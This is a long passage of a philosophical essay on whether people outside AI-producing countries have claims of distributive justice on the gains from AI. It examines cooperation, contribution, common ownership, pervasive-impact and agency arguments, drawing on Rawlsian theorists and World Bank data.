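Freeman argues that distributive justice presupposes social cooperation, but Abizadeh points out that cooperation in Rawls's sense already includes fair terms. Rawls contrasts cooperation with mere coordination, such as carrying out an absolute ruler's orders. If only people who already cooperated on fair terms had claims of justice, the victims of unfair terms would have none. Abizadeh concludes that the cooperation theory can require at most social interaction for justice to apply, and that ordinary trade is enough.

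The political philosopher Brian Barry had argued that trade alone does not give people claims to distributive shares. He thought those claims require a scheme that supplies public goods on reciprocal terms, and that traders owe each other only a fair return for what they exchange. The prehistoric Beaker Folk traded pottery and weapons with their neighbors, he wrote, but nobody would call them all a single cooperative enterprise. Abizadeh answers that nobody can say what a fair return is without judging the background conditions. Suppose the data worker in B accepts $2 an hour. Whether that is fair depends partly on what other jobs she could get, and those depend on B's schools, debts and export terms. If we ignore these conditions, a "fair" return is just the going rate. Abizadeh adds that fair exchange may be impossible without some public goods, in which case justice requires people to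 provide them.

Abizadeh doubts that just global institutions are impossible, but says that if they were, people would still have to use the next best means of achieving justice.

Freeman could make a deeper reply. Risse (2011), in *Global Justice*, quotes him as holding that principles of justice "depend upon the kinds of institutions or practices to be regulated". On his view, philosophers have to construct the principles from ideas central to how those practices work, so we cannot first decide what A and D should each receive and then design institutions to deliver it. This reply is weaker here than it would be in a world with no trade or property law, because the developer already owns property, signs contracts and sells its services abroad. These are practices to regulate, even though many separate states make the rules for them.

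Abizadeh seems right that the lack of one worldwide structure does not by itself defeat outsiders' claims. He has not shown that people who trade with each other are owed anything like equal shares, because fair terms of trade might require only fair prices and wages. But his weak condition covers nearly everyone, and would exclude only people who live almost entirely apart from the world economy. The resident of D has no dealings with A, but if she buys rice from a merchant in B who also sells to A, she belongs to the same network of exchange.

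### People who cannot contribute

Abizadeh also cites the philosopher Robert Goodin's objection that if justice governs cooperation for mutual advantage, it leaves out people too ill or disabled to contribute. Rawls agreed that an adequate theory could not exclude people born with severe disabilities, but he was unsure whether his own could include them.

Sangiovanni, as Heaney reports, notes that disabled citizens obey the law, pay taxes and uphold social rules like everyone else, yet face prejudice, inaccessible buildings and inflexible working hours. On his theory, they can demand equality as contributors who have not received the return they are owed. This argument covers most disabled people, but not someone whose cognitive disability is so severe that she cannot follow a law.

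Freeman would offer redress to a citizen of A who could never contribute, but he would offer it to the resident of D too, so her claim would be of the same kind as a poor foreigner's. Few people who favor equality among citizens would accept that. They could say that she belongs to A whether or not she contributes, but then her claim comes from membership, and they would need another argument for why membership matters so much.

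### Reciprocity across borders

Heaney accepts Sangiovanni's principle but disputes his facts. In his main example, Alan lives in a rich state and owns a mineral mine in a poor one. Bernardo works in the mine for low pay under weak safety rules. The mine's profits help Alan live as he chooses, and his taxes pay for services that help his fellow citizens do the same. Bernardo has helped provide these goods without a fair return. Heaney thinks Bernardo is in the same position as a poor resident of the nightwatchman state, and that Alan therefore owes him equality on Sangiovanni's own principle. Such ownership is common. Heaney cites Thomas Piketty's estimate that non-Africans own about a fifth of Africa's capital and perhaps half of its manufacturing capital.

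One might object that Alan and Bernardo have only an economic relationship, whereas citizens share a political one. Heaney answers that foreign owners also affect politics. Competition for minerals can weaken already fragile governments, and owners like Alan profit from the weak regulation that results. Heaney concludes only that Alan's foreign income should be taxed to benefit Bernardo and others in his position. He does not claim to have shown that justice requires equal prospects for everyone in the two countries.

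The part of the argument about taxes may justify too many claims. Someone in D who pays $20 a month for a chatbot also adds to the developer's revenue and, in a small way, to A's taxes. If that were enough, almost any purchase from a foreign company would give the customer a claim to equality with its owners. Heaney makes a better argument when he discusses trade between states, stressing that people abroad submit to laws that benefit others. Bernardo respects Alan's title to the mine, much as the poor in a nightwatchman state respect the property of the rich. The data worker in B likewise keeps the developer's secrets and leaves its property alone. Sangiovanni could reply that the worker upholds B's legal system and not A's, but the developer relies on both.

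### Who contributes to AI

Data workers are among the easiest contributors to identify. They label images and text, correct models' answers and screen out violent or sexual material. The National Catholic Register's *What Does ChatGPT Have to Do With Slavery?*, citing the television program 60 Minutes, reports that these workers often earn between $1.50 and $2 an hour and work 20-hour shifts, with little or no mental health support. Many are relatively well educated but can find few other jobs. The article values the industry at nearly $4 billion, which is less than 3% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn in a year.

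The evidence on minerals is more about the risk of forced labor than about pay. Walk Free (2026), an organization that campaigns against modern slavery, lists the supply chains behind the growth of AI, including critical minerals, electronics, logistics, data centers and data annotation, and says many of these sectors already face elevated risks of forced labor. This warning is about whole sectors and does not show that any particular developer's chips contain minerals mined with forced labor. A miner who had been forced to work would have a complaint in corrective justice.

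Many more people have contributed training data, most of them without payment. Models learn from encyclopedia articles, forum posts, books and code that people mostly wrote for other reasons. In his *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo XIV asks people to build technology for the common good and also discusses data from poorer countries. According to Christian Today's *Pope warns of digital neocolonialism*, he fears that others will exploit these countries' health records and genetic data for economic or geopolitical advantage.

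Publicly funded research and schooling are harder to trace to particular people. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list universities, scientific laboratories, a healthy and educated workforce, and energy and transport networks among the public inputs to AI, but they do not estimate how much any country has supplied. Their list makes it plausible that the developer depends on a very large number of people. However, some of these inputs, such as A's own schools and power grid, would support the claims of A's taxpayers more than anyone else's.

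### The argument from inherited knowledge

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call humanity's accumulated ideas, data and methods the "global tree of knowledge", and base two arguments on it. One is that AI developers inherit knowledge they could not have done without. Modern computers, for example, depend on binary logic that Leibniz and Boole worked out generations ago.

On this argument, science is a practice that many generations have kept up for a common purpose, which Francis Bacon described in 1605 as "the relief of man's estate". Under a norm that the sociologist Robert Merton called communalism, people who draw on the common stock of knowledge should also add to it. The developer has drawn on it heavily and so should give something back. It would usually do this by publishing its findings, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think this could be dangerous if the findings also had harmful uses, and might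 be too little even if they were safe. The developer could instead provide useful tools or pay for education and health care. More people could then take part in research, including some of the "lost Einsteins" who would have made important inventions if they had grown up with the means.

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains a well-known objection to debts of this kind. In his example, your neighbors set up a public address system, and each of them spends one day a year entertaining everyone else. You never agreed to join, but you have sometimes opened your window and enjoyed the broadcasts. Nozick thought you would not have to give up a day when your turn came. More generally, he denied that people can create an enforceable debt by giving others benefits they did not ask for.

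Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that developers do far more than open a window. They gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and train models on it to make money. This weakens the comparison, because developers do not receive the benefit passively. But active use does not always create a debt. A publisher who prints Shakespeare's plays and an engineer who uses Pythagoras's theorem to design a bridge both deliberately use earlier work and profit from it. They leave as much of it for everyone else as there was before, and few people think that either owes humanity a share.

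So the argument also needs the norms of science. Researchers who publish expect others to build on their results and publish in turn, and a company that relied on this while keeping all its own results secret would be treating them unfairly. People who wrote old forum posts had no such understanding with one another. Some of them object to any use of their work in training, but that objection is about consent, not reciprocity. A developer that owes something to science could meet that obligation by publishing its own results, which would help the resident of D only if someone there could use them.

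Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also consider the objection that nobody at the developer chose to join this practice, because they were all born into a world full of other people's knowledge. They reply that this casts doubt on using force to collect the debt, but much less on whether fairness requires some contribution. They point out that Nozick's argument was only about enforceable obligations. This reply may save the duty, but it makes the duty much less useful to outsiders. If nobody may enforce it, the resident of D could not cite it as a reason for A to tax the developer on her behalf.

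If the purpose of science is to relieve human need, a person outside the institutions that govern AI developers may have a claim on the gains from AI as one of the people science is meant to serve. She may have this claim even though she did none of the work of Newton and Boole, who can no longer collect what anyone owes them for it. Similarly, if someone leaves money for the widows of a town, the trustees must spend it on widows, including those who never paid in. The comparison is limited because a trust's founder can bind its trustees, whereas nobody had the authority to fix the purpose of science for everyone who would later use it.

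### The argument from present contributions

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's other argument is about people alive now. They argue that miners, teachers, transport workers and taxpayers all help to make AI possible, and that people who contribute to a joint effort should get something back. They quote the philosopher John Broome, who holds that fairness requires satisfying stronger claims more than weaker ones, but still satisfying weaker ones to some degree.

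One objection is that most of these people have already been paid, data workers by the developer, miners by the mine and teachers by the government. On this view, they have no more claim on the developer's profits than a baker who sells bread to its engineers. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that wages, prices and taxes return a lot to contributors, but doubt that the amount is fair.

In *A Précis of On Global Justice*, Risse (2012) proposes a principle for trade that could apply to data workers. Under this principle, no country may gain at the expense of the people who do the work. A country gains at their expense if human rights violations brought them into the work. It also does so if the work doesn't make them as much better off as the value of their contribution warrants, unless they accepted the arrangement voluntarily.

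The data worker is probably better off with the job, but her contribution can be valued either by what the developer would lose if she alone stopped work or by what it would lose if all data workers did. The first figure is little more than her wage, because the developer could soon replace her. The second is far more than data workers earn, because without them the developer might be unable to finish its models. Not every group can receive the larger figure, however. Engineers, chip makers and electricity workers are just as indispensable as groups, and paying each group the full value that would be lost without it would take more than the developer is worth. A fair return probably lies between the two figures, but Risse's principle does not determine where. It is also hard to call her acceptance of the job voluntary if she could find no other decent one.

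The reply about wages does not apply to people who were never on a payroll, such as those who wrote the training data. For them, the main difficulty is measuring what each person contributed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that since nobody can trace all the contributions, the best practical course is to make sure that everyone benefits, including farmers, fishers and people on remote islands. This is reasonable where millions of people have each contributed a little, but less convincing for data workers, because their employers know who they are and how many hours they worked.

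### An equal share or a fair return

Arguments from contribution mostly support unequal claims. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that major contributors may deserve larger returns, but deny that anyone has a moral claim to all the benefit. A developer could agree with them and still keep most of its gains, since others already share in the benefit through the taxes it pays and the services it sells around the world.

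At present, the data worker would gain much more from a fair return than from an equal share for everyone. At $2 an hour, she earns about $4,000 in a year of 40-hour weeks. If the generative AI market's revenue were divided equally among everyone, she would receive about $25. Doubling the data industry's income would cost its customers about $4 billion, or 2% of that revenue. If all the extra money went to workers, their pay would at least double.

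A fair return also differs from humanitarian help because it depends on what she contributed and is still owed once she has enough to live on. If the value of her contribution rises with the value of the models, her claim may rise too. But to claim equality with the engineer, she would need both Sangiovanni's principle and Heaney's argument that it applies across borders.

### Common ownership of the earth

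Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that the argument from present contributions may not cover everyone unless humanity also owns natural resources in common. Nobody made the copper and rare earths in a data center, or the land it stands on. Thomas Paine argued in the 1790s that the uncultivated earth was the common property of the human race, and that those who took parts of it owed something to everyone else. This kind of claim does not depend on work, so a child or a severely disabled person has it as much as anyone.

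Catholic social teaching contains a similar idea, that God intended the goods of the earth for everyone and that owners must use their property with this in mind. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite Leo XIV as a recent source for it. Risse defends a secular version. He imagines that the population of the United States has shrunk to two people, who can still guard the borders with electronic equipment, and says that they should surely let others in. If so, a state's control over part of the earth does not cancel everyone else's claim to it.

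The extent of the claim depends on the kind of ownership. Risse argues that the distribution of the earth's original resources is just only if everyone can use them to meet basic needs, or lives under a system of property that gives them the same opportunity. The resident of D therefore has a claim of justice, but it extends only to basic needs.

Left-libertarians go further, holding that people own themselves and their labor but have equal claims to natural resources. Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne defend a global resource trust. In Steiner's version, those who take natural resources pay their value into a fund, which divides it equally among everyone alive. The resident of D would receive a payment however well off she was. But the fund would cover only the value of resources before anyone worked on them. The metals in an advanced chip are worth a small fraction of its price, and most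 of the developer's value comes from design, training and software.

Knowledge might also belong to everyone. René Cassin, who helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, regarded science as part of the common heritage of mankind. Old knowledge resembles a natural resource in one way, since no living person created it. But when the developer uses copper, it leaves less for other people, which isn't true when it uses Boole's logic. Other people would have a stronger complaint if the developer patented or otherwise closed off something they could have used.

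Under Steiner's scheme, the resident of D would gain when developers bid up the price of land, minerals and energy sites, but not when a developer grew richer from a better training method that used no more of these resources.

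## Far-reaching effects on people's prospects

A better training method may use no extra copper or land, yet it can change the lives of people far from the developer. Suppose a new model can handle customer complaints, so a bank in country A closes its call center in country B. The staff there never worked for the developer and took no orders from A's government, but they lost their jobs because of what happened in A. Rawls's second reason for concentrating on the basic structure, its far-reaching effects on people's prospects, may give people like them a claim of justice.

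### Rawls's second reason

This reason concerns how institutions affect the people who grow up under them. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls wrote that the effects of the basic structure are "so profound and pervasive, and present from birth". A child born into the poorest family in A starts life under laws on inheritance, schooling and wages that she did not choose. Those laws affect how long she stays at school and what she earns. Rawls thought that institutions also shape people's ambitions and character. The child might never think of becoming an engineer because nobody she knows is one.

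Abizadeh calls the view based on this reason the pervasive impact theory. It holds that principles of justice apply to the major institutions that deeply affect people's prospects in life, and that everyone whose prospects those institutions shape has a claim. The theory therefore includes a citizen of A whose disability prevents her from contributing to the economy, since A's institutions affect her at least as much as they affect anyone else. It may include foreigners too, because an economic system usually also affects people who take no part in it.

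Someone who accepts the theory but wants to keep distributive justice within borders has to deny that any institution, domestic or international, deeply affects people outside its own society. Rawls came close to saying this in *The Law of Peoples*, where he argued that people's prospects in poor countries depend mostly on their own political culture. Abizadeh finds such claims "rather dodgy", because outside factors help shape domestic ones. He considers this argument the weakest of those that appeal to the basic structure to justify keeping distributive justice within borders.

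### Two closed societies

Abizadeh separates effects from cooperation by imagining two societies with no trade, migration or other contact. One pollutes the air, or poisons lakes downstream, and makes life worse for people in the other. The polluters give no orders and make no threats. By Valentini's broad definition they might still be coercing their neighbors, since they foreseeably and avoidably limit what the neighbors can do. But then "coercion" means little more than a serious effect that someone could have prevented.

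The people downstream clearly have a complaint, but it may not entitle them to a share of the polluters' wealth. Suppose the pollution costs each person downstream $1,000 a year. If the polluters stop and pay compensation for the damage, they arguably owe nothing more, even if the polluters' income later doubles.

The effect of A's own laws on the cleaner is much harder to quantify. Nobody can say what she would have earned without any law of property or contract, because nearly everything she has depends on those laws. Compensation would have to restore her to some earlier or independent position, and she has none. We can only compare how she fares under these rules with how she would fare under others, which is a comparison of shares. This is a reason for the theory to require effects that are pervasive as well as serious, since a limited effect calls for compensation, while an effect on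 nearly every part of someone's life may call for a fair share.

### AI as part of the basic structure

In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) argues that some AI systems now belong to the basic structure. Courts use risk scores in bail and parole decisions, welfare offices use algorithms to decide who gets support, and banks use them to decide who gets a loan. In his view, these systems change how the institutions work. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale: when a credit-scoring system labels someone a risk, the lender charges her more, which makes her more likely to default.

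Gabriel holds that such systems meet both of Rawls's reasons for applying principles of justice to an institution. They deeply affect people's lives, and they affect background fairness because they turn a person's past choices into her future opportunities and can let inequalities build up. He concludes that the difference principle applies to them, so an AI system with a central role in the economy should make the worst-off people at least as well off as any other design would. He doesn't think it is enough to let companies design what they like and redistribute the money afterwards, partly because a cash payment may not repair the loss of self-respect that a badly designed system causes.

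Gabriel writes about the citizens of one society, but people in other countries also depend on such systems. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), the Kenyan mobile money service M-PESA used AI credit scoring to target 18 million people who had lacked banking services. The report warns that such scoring can amplify existing biases. If a lender in B used the developer's model and wrongly refused a farmer a loan, the farmer would lose as much as a farmer in A would.

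Her complaint, though, would be about how the system is designed and used. It could require the lender, and perhaps the developer, to make the scores fairer to poor people in B, but it would not entitle her to the developer's stock. The credit market that determines her prospects is also mainly B's responsibility. Prices partly connect the fairness of the system to the distribution of the gains. If B's hospitals and banks depended on the model, the price of using it would affect people there much as a tax does, and a lower price would move some of the gains from A to B.

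The argument's reach also depends on whether deep effects are enough by themselves. Gabriel thinks search and recommendation systems probably have such effects, because they influence what people believe and want, but he is less sure that they affect background fairness and leaves their status open. The pervasive impact theory would include these systems, along with their users abroad.

### The world economy

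Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make an argument that does not depend on who helped to make AI or who uses it. They start with the world economy, which they think already calls for principles of justice. People cooperate in it on a huge scale through trade, capital markets and migration. The world economy is also coercive, since treaties and international bodies set its rules and penalize those who break them, and it deeply affects people's lives in ways they did not choose.

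Cooperation and coercion gave outsiders only limited claims when we considered them separately, but they may support stronger claims when combined with unchosen effects. Trading with someone may not give her much of a claim on you if she can easily trade elsewhere. Her claim is stronger if a single set of rules governs nearly all trade and she cannot earn a living outside it. The resident of D is in this position even if she has never bought anything from A.

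Philosophers who accept this much disagree about which principles of justice apply to the world economy. Caney and Beitz would apply the same principles as within a state, while Joshua Cohen, Charles Sabel and David Miller defend weaker ones. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the present system fails even the weaker tests, citing the 650 million people who suffer from hunger and the 150 million children with stunted growth. These figures alone don't show that international rules are to blame, since hunger can have domestic causes. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also point to particular practices. Trade rules often shelter industries in rich countries while destabilizing those in poorer ones. Other countries let a ruling elite sell off its nation's natural resources. Companies often escape liability for what they do abroad.

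To explain why AI developers should have to make up for bad trade rules, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh follow the philosopher Iris Marion Young. She held that everyone who helps keep an unjust system going shares responsibility for changing it, and that the powerful may bear more of that responsibility. Developers profit from the world economy, and they control a technology that could greatly improve living standards.

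On this argument, sharing the gains from AI is a way to remedy injustice in the world economy. An oil company with the same profits and ability to help might owe just as much. If governments reformed the rules to make the system fair, this reason for sharing would disappear, unless fairness required a worldwide difference principle. In that case, that principle would apply to the gains from AI along with all other wealth. The argument therefore gives the resident of D a claim, but not one specific to AI.

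### What AI is doing in poorer countries

A claim specifically about AI needs evidence that AI itself has far-reaching effects on outsiders. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote a 2021 warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI and related automation threatened to reverse what developing countries had gained over half a century from joining the world economy. Korinek and Stiglitz also stressed that this was avoidable. The World Bank describes one way it could happen. AI takes a lot of capital to produce and can replace labor, so it may shift trade in favor of countries with plenty of capital.

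So far, AI seems to have replaced fewer workers in poorer countries than in rich ones. To estimate the risk of automation, researchers divide each occupation into tasks and judge how many AI could perform. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. AI could make workers markedly more productive in 16.2% of jobs in the poorer group and 18.7% in the richer one. These figures describe what AI could do, and they would rise if it spread to manual work. In the World Bank's most advanced scenario, more than half of employment in low- and middle-income countries would be exposed to AI by 2035.

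Job advertisements give some indication of AI's effects so far. The World Bank's study of 84 economies from 2021 to 2025 found a large fall in advertisements for jobs AI could replace in high-income countries after the release of ChatGPT. Elsewhere the fall was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the data do not fully represent poorer countries. Research on about 196,000 firms in South Asia, however, found that advertisements fell by 1.6% overall, and by more at firms with close ties to foreign markets. In the white-collar occupations where AI could most easily replace people, monthly listings fell by about 20%.

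Such jobs are few but important to countries trying to grow. In Kenya, information technology, professional services and finance accounted for 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019.

The evidence on call centers is mixed. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that Philippine call center employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, while large American companies cut thousands of support jobs at home. The World Bank puts employment in the country's whole outsourcing sector at about 1.3 million, so the sources may be counting different things.

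Some of the work that those companies cut may have moved to the Philippines. But most of the period came before the release of ChatGPT, so the growth is weak evidence about the effects of modern chatbots. AI can make it easier to move work abroad. Fortune (2026) cites research finding that an early AI feature that translated eBay listings raised exports by 17.5%. The World Bank found some studies in which AI increased the offshoring of services, some in which it reduced it, and some in which it had no measurable effect. Nobody can yet say with much confidence whether call center workers in poorer countries will lose or gain overall.

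There is better evidence that rich countries are gaining more. Using website traffic, researchers estimated that nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. The rate of use was about 36 times as high in the rich countries, although the share of jobs suited to AI was only about three times as high. The World Bank attributes the difference to people and firms in poorer countries being less ready to use AI productively. For example, nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity.

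A country's ability to pay for power lines depends partly on its trade and access to credit. The figures therefore don't separate domestic causes from foreign ones, though Rawls could cite them as evidence that domestic conditions matter most.

Growth forecasts show a similar gap. In the most optimistic case the World Bank reports, AI raises potential annual growth in the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies, and from 4.1% to 4.9% in emerging and developing ones. The Bank also expects the gap in the share of people using AI to grow from 24 percentage points in 2025 to 46 in 2035, if AI spreads roughly as the internet did. It sees a "high probability" that AI will increase inequality between countries.

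The Bank nevertheless calls AI a lifeline that could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The two statements are compatible, because poor countries can gain a lot while rich ones gain more. In a randomized trial in Ghana, a mathematics tutor that students used by text message raised scores by about a year's worth of learning and cost about $5 per student to run. Students benefit from this whether or not Ghana catches up with richer countries.

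The UN's scientific panel on AI released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (UN, 2026). The panel warned about uneven adoption of AI, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026). This concern is consistent with the World Bank's scenarios, but neither supports a prediction that AI will leave most poor countries worse off than they would have been without it.

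### How deep an effect must be

Losing a job can transform one person's life while most of her neighbors are unaffected. Defenders of the pervasive impact theory therefore need to specify whether they mean effects on individuals or on whole populations, and how large those effects must be. Rawls's example sets a high standard, because a society's laws affect people from birth and in almost everything they do. A customer service model introduced when a worker is 35 does not affect her that way, though AI may come closer to doing so for a child whose school and clinic depend on it.

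The answer also depends on how much we count as one institution. The developer's models may have little effect on the resident of D, but A's trade policy, company law and technology together probably have more, and the world economy more still. A supporter of the theory can nearly always find a deep effect by adding more institutions, but then the resident's claim is on the benefits of the whole system, not on those of AI in particular.

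Perhaps we should drop the threshold and let a person's claim grow with the size of the effects on them. This avoids giving a full claim to someone just above the threshold and nothing to someone just below it. But it would give most outsiders only a small claim, much less than the equal treatment that the citizen of A can demand.

### Failing to benefit someone

Suppose the resident of D would earn $3,000 a year in a world without AI and $5,000 if A shared its gains widely. She actually earns $3,100, because better weather forecasts help her farm. That is $100 more than she would earn without AI, but $1,900 less than she would if A shared its gains. Whether A's laws have harmed or helped her depends on which comparison we choose.

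Rawls uses the second kind of comparison within A, so the cleaner can complain if other laws would have given her much more. A defender of borders can reply that A's laws govern the cleaner's whole livelihood, so A is responsible for what she doesn't receive as well as for what she does. A's laws don't govern the livelihood of the resident of D. Counting the missing $1,900 as something A has done to that resident therefore assumes that A should consider her interests when it makes its laws, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

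This seems the most serious problem for the theory as applied to AI, because the World Bank mainly expects poorer countries to gain less rather than lose outright. If Korinek and Stiglitz's forecast came true, the problem would largely disappear, because people would be worse off than in a world without AI and could point to a loss without assuming any duty to share. Some outsiders can already do so, including people who can no longer rent chips because of export controls, and the call center staff in B.

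### Losing out to competition

Even an actual loss does not always call for compensation. If a better bakery opens across the street and takes a baker's customers, the new owner owes him nothing. The call center staff have also lost work to a rival with a better or cheaper service.

But the baker's government taxes his rival and may pay for the baker's retraining, unemployment benefit and children's schooling. He can accept the risks of competition partly because he shares in the gains. The staff in B face competition from A's developer but are outside A's system of taxes and benefits. B may have a safety net, but the World Bank notes that social insurance coverage in developing countries is generally low. If A wants its companies to be free to compete in B, the staff can reasonably ask A to help insure them against the resulting losses.

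This is a better argument for them than pointing to the size of the effect, because it explains why an ordinary business loss could create a claim. It supports something like several years of income support or the cost of retraining. It would support a lasting share of A's gains only if their prospects depended on A's economy about as much as the baker's do. It gives weaker support to a claim by the resident of D, who has lost no job to the developer.

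### Why only institutions

If principles of justice apply to institutions because of their deep effects on people's prospects, it is unclear why they should apply only to institutions. The developer's decision to sell a customer service model may affect more people than many of A's laws do. The philosopher G. A. Cohen made this objection to Rawls and extended it to personal choices.

Pogge replied that fairness is only one of the things that matter morally, and that it may be best to assign it to institutions so that people and companies can pursue other worthwhile aims within fair rules. For instance, A could tax the developer and leave it free to concentrate on making good models. Abizadeh objects that this reply relies on Rawls's practical reason for focusing on institutions, not on the depth of their effects. The practical reason concerns who can best carry out justice, which could change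 with the circumstances. If A taxes the developer but spends nothing on the call center staff in B, the staff can ask why the developer should leave fairness to A.

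## Whether justice requires an institution able to deliver it

The call center staff in B could put that question to the developer, to A's government or to an international body. Saladin Meckled-Garcia, a political philosopher at University College London, thinks that none of the three can owe them a fair share of A's gains. In a 2008 article, he argued that a principle of distributive justice must assign duties to a particular person or institution, and that none is in a position to carry out such a principle for the whole world. Philosophers call this the agency argument because it starts from the agent who would have to do the sharing, whereas Blake and Sangiovanni start from what people do to or for one another.

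### The argument in steps

In outline, it runs like this:

1. A principle of justice is incomplete unless it names an agent who can act on it and can justifiably bear the burdens of doing so.
2. People's shares are the combined result of countless purchases, investments, jobs and laws. No individual, company or single government can foresee or control that result across the world.
3. Only a body with authority to set taxes, property law and other background rules, and to keep adjusting them, can secure fair shares among the people who live under those rules.
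4. No such body exists for the world as a whole.
5. So principles of distributive justice do not apply to the world as a whole.

Other moral principles still do, in Meckled-Garcia's view, including duties to rescue people in danger and not to wrong them.

He compares a principle without an agent to a sentence without a subject. "The worst-off should have more" leaves open who should give it to them, and until we know that, we cannot tell whether the principle is too demanding. Barry and Valentini, in *Egalitarian challenges to global egalitarianism* (2009), quote his conditions. A principle must set definite duties, specify who has them and where that agent may act, and serve some value by guiding what the agent does. They also quote Freeman's similar argument that a worldwide difference principle would have "no legal person to implement it".

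The claim about foresight is easiest to see in a market. Meckled-Garcia's *Does the WTO Violate Human Rights (and Do I Help It)?* describes a fall in the price of rice that puts poor farmers out of business. Subsidized farmers elsewhere may have sold cheaply, but currency markets, other governments' policies and bargain-hunting shoppers also contributed. No seller can work out how much his sales added to the farmers' risk. Similarly, if the developer halved the price of its customer service model, some call centers in B would close, while small firms in D might win foreign customers for the first time. The developer could not calculate the net effect on the world's poorest people, so it could not set its price on that basis.

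Even someone with perfect foresight might object to the burden of a personal duty to secure other people's basic needs. Meckled-Garcia argues that if each of us had such a duty, we could choose a career or a relationship only if it helped to meet those needs. A tax system avoids this because once an engineer in A has paid what she owes, she can do what she likes with the rest of her money.

In *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, Valentini accepts part of the argument that justice requires an institution able to deliver it. She holds that principles of distributive justice bind institutions first and individuals only indirectly, because no individual can determine what millions of other people do. On her view, if a country taxes its rich too lightly, the rich have to support a better tax law, but they don't have to make up the difference by sending money to the poor privately.

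The agency argument still allows outsiders some claims of distributive justice. The resident of D, for example, seems to have a claim against D. If D taxes what the developer sells there, she can demand that D's government spend the revenue fairly. So she may have a claim of justice on some of the gains from AI, but only on the part her own state can reach.

### Justice as a way of treating people

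Many people will find the conclusion hard to accept. A child in D may die of a disease that a child in A would easily survive, and this seems unjust whether or not anyone has the authority to put it right. Simon Caney makes a similar point with two economies that have no contact, one rich and the other very poor.

Meckled-Garcia replied in 2016 that such objections beg the question, because the critics already assume an outcome-focused view. He holds that "just" and "unjust" primarily describe how an institution with authority treats the people under it, and apply to the resulting distribution only derivatively. An examiner who gives two equally good papers different marks treats one of the students unfairly. If two examiners at separate universities mark to different standards, equally good papers may also get different marks, but neither examiner has favored anyone. Someone who thinks the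 two cases are equally unfair is already judging by outcomes.

He also thinks people can get some goods, which he calls relational goods, only through the way political institutions treat them. Suppose A's legislature ignores the cleaner's interests, but a labor shortage happens to raise her pay to what a fair law would have given her. She still lacks a government that counts her interests equally with the shareholders', and no employer or foreign donor could give her that. A could send money to the resident of D, but it could not give her this kind of equal treatment, because it does not govern her.

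This explains well why citizens can expect something from their state that foreigners can't, but it is less clear why it should settle who gets the money. The cleaner wants fair treatment, but she also wants to pay her rent, and the resident of D has rent to pay too. In 2016, however, Meckled-Garcia aimed only to show that his conception of justice is not obviously incoherent and that the usual objections assume it is false. If he is right, those objections do not refute it, but someone who begins with outcomes still has no reason to change her mind.

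One reason Meckled-Garcia offers for changing it is that his view considers from the start what we can fairly ask of an agent. A critic who judges by outcomes can work out what the resident of D should have and only then look for someone to pay. Meckled-Garcia considers what A's taxpayers must give up as part of deciding whether there is a principle at all. This is a real advantage, but critics can also take account of such burdens by saying that the distribution is unjust and that there is a limit to what A must do about it.

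### Doing something without doing everything

Barry and Valentini agree that a principle needs somebody who can act on it, alone or with others. But they deny that anyone must be able to fulfill it completely, or that the duties must be as definite as Meckled-Garcia wants.

Freeman objects that under a worldwide difference principle, each country would have to calculate how its many decisions affected the worst-off people in the world. Barry and Valentini reply that nobody asks this of a single government agency at home. Food inspectors, for example, don't apply the difference principle to every restaurant. Countries could instead work together to change the rules on trade, migration and natural resources, and see whether the poorest did better. Freeman shows only that some agents would fail if they tried one particular method, but to show that a worldwide principle has no agent, a critic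 would have to prove that no one can do anything to further it.

They also argue that a principle of justice can apply even if agents are unwilling to act on it. In 1800 perhaps nobody in the United States could have brought about full racial equality within a few years, and most people with power did not want it, but we would not conclude that principles of racial equality did not apply there. Similarly, when only men could vote, justice required reform even though there was no list of what each citizen should do about it.

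These examples are weaker than they look, because in both cases an institution had the authority to change the law. A legislature that refuses to give women the vote has the power to do so but is unwilling. Barry and Valentini's example of a failed state is better, because after years of war and corruption there may be no court, tax office or army able to make shares fair. They take it as obvious that demands for equality still apply there. Meckled-Garcia could answer that the people of a failed state have urgent claims to safety and a working government, and that claims to fair shares will follow once they have one. This view is possible, but it means that warlords who destroy a state also destroy its poorest citizens' claims to equality.

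Meckled-Garcia's (2011) complaint about the proposal itself is harder to dismiss. *International law and the limits of global justice* describes Barry and Valentini as offering agents an aim to "promote" in place of clear principles and obligations. A gift of $1 million from A to D promotes equality a little, and a gift of $100 billion promotes it a lot, but the resident of D can't say in either case whether A has given what it owes. Citizens often can't say this about their own governments either, but they have a legislature that is supposed to decide the amount and courts that can enforce its decision.

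### States acting together

De Bres (2013), in *Disaggregating Global Justice*, accepts that nobody can arrange the whole world economy fairly, but rejects the conclusion that distributive justice stops at borders. She argues that a state can manage its own economy because it is unified (it can act on one decision), supreme (no higher authority can overrule it) and comprehensive (it has power over everyone in its territory and every part of their common life). Only a world state would have all three features worldwide, and de Bres thinks such a state is neither feasible nor desirable. But a group of states can manage something smaller. Members of the World Trade Organization can look at who has gained from its rules and negotiate fairer ones in the next round.

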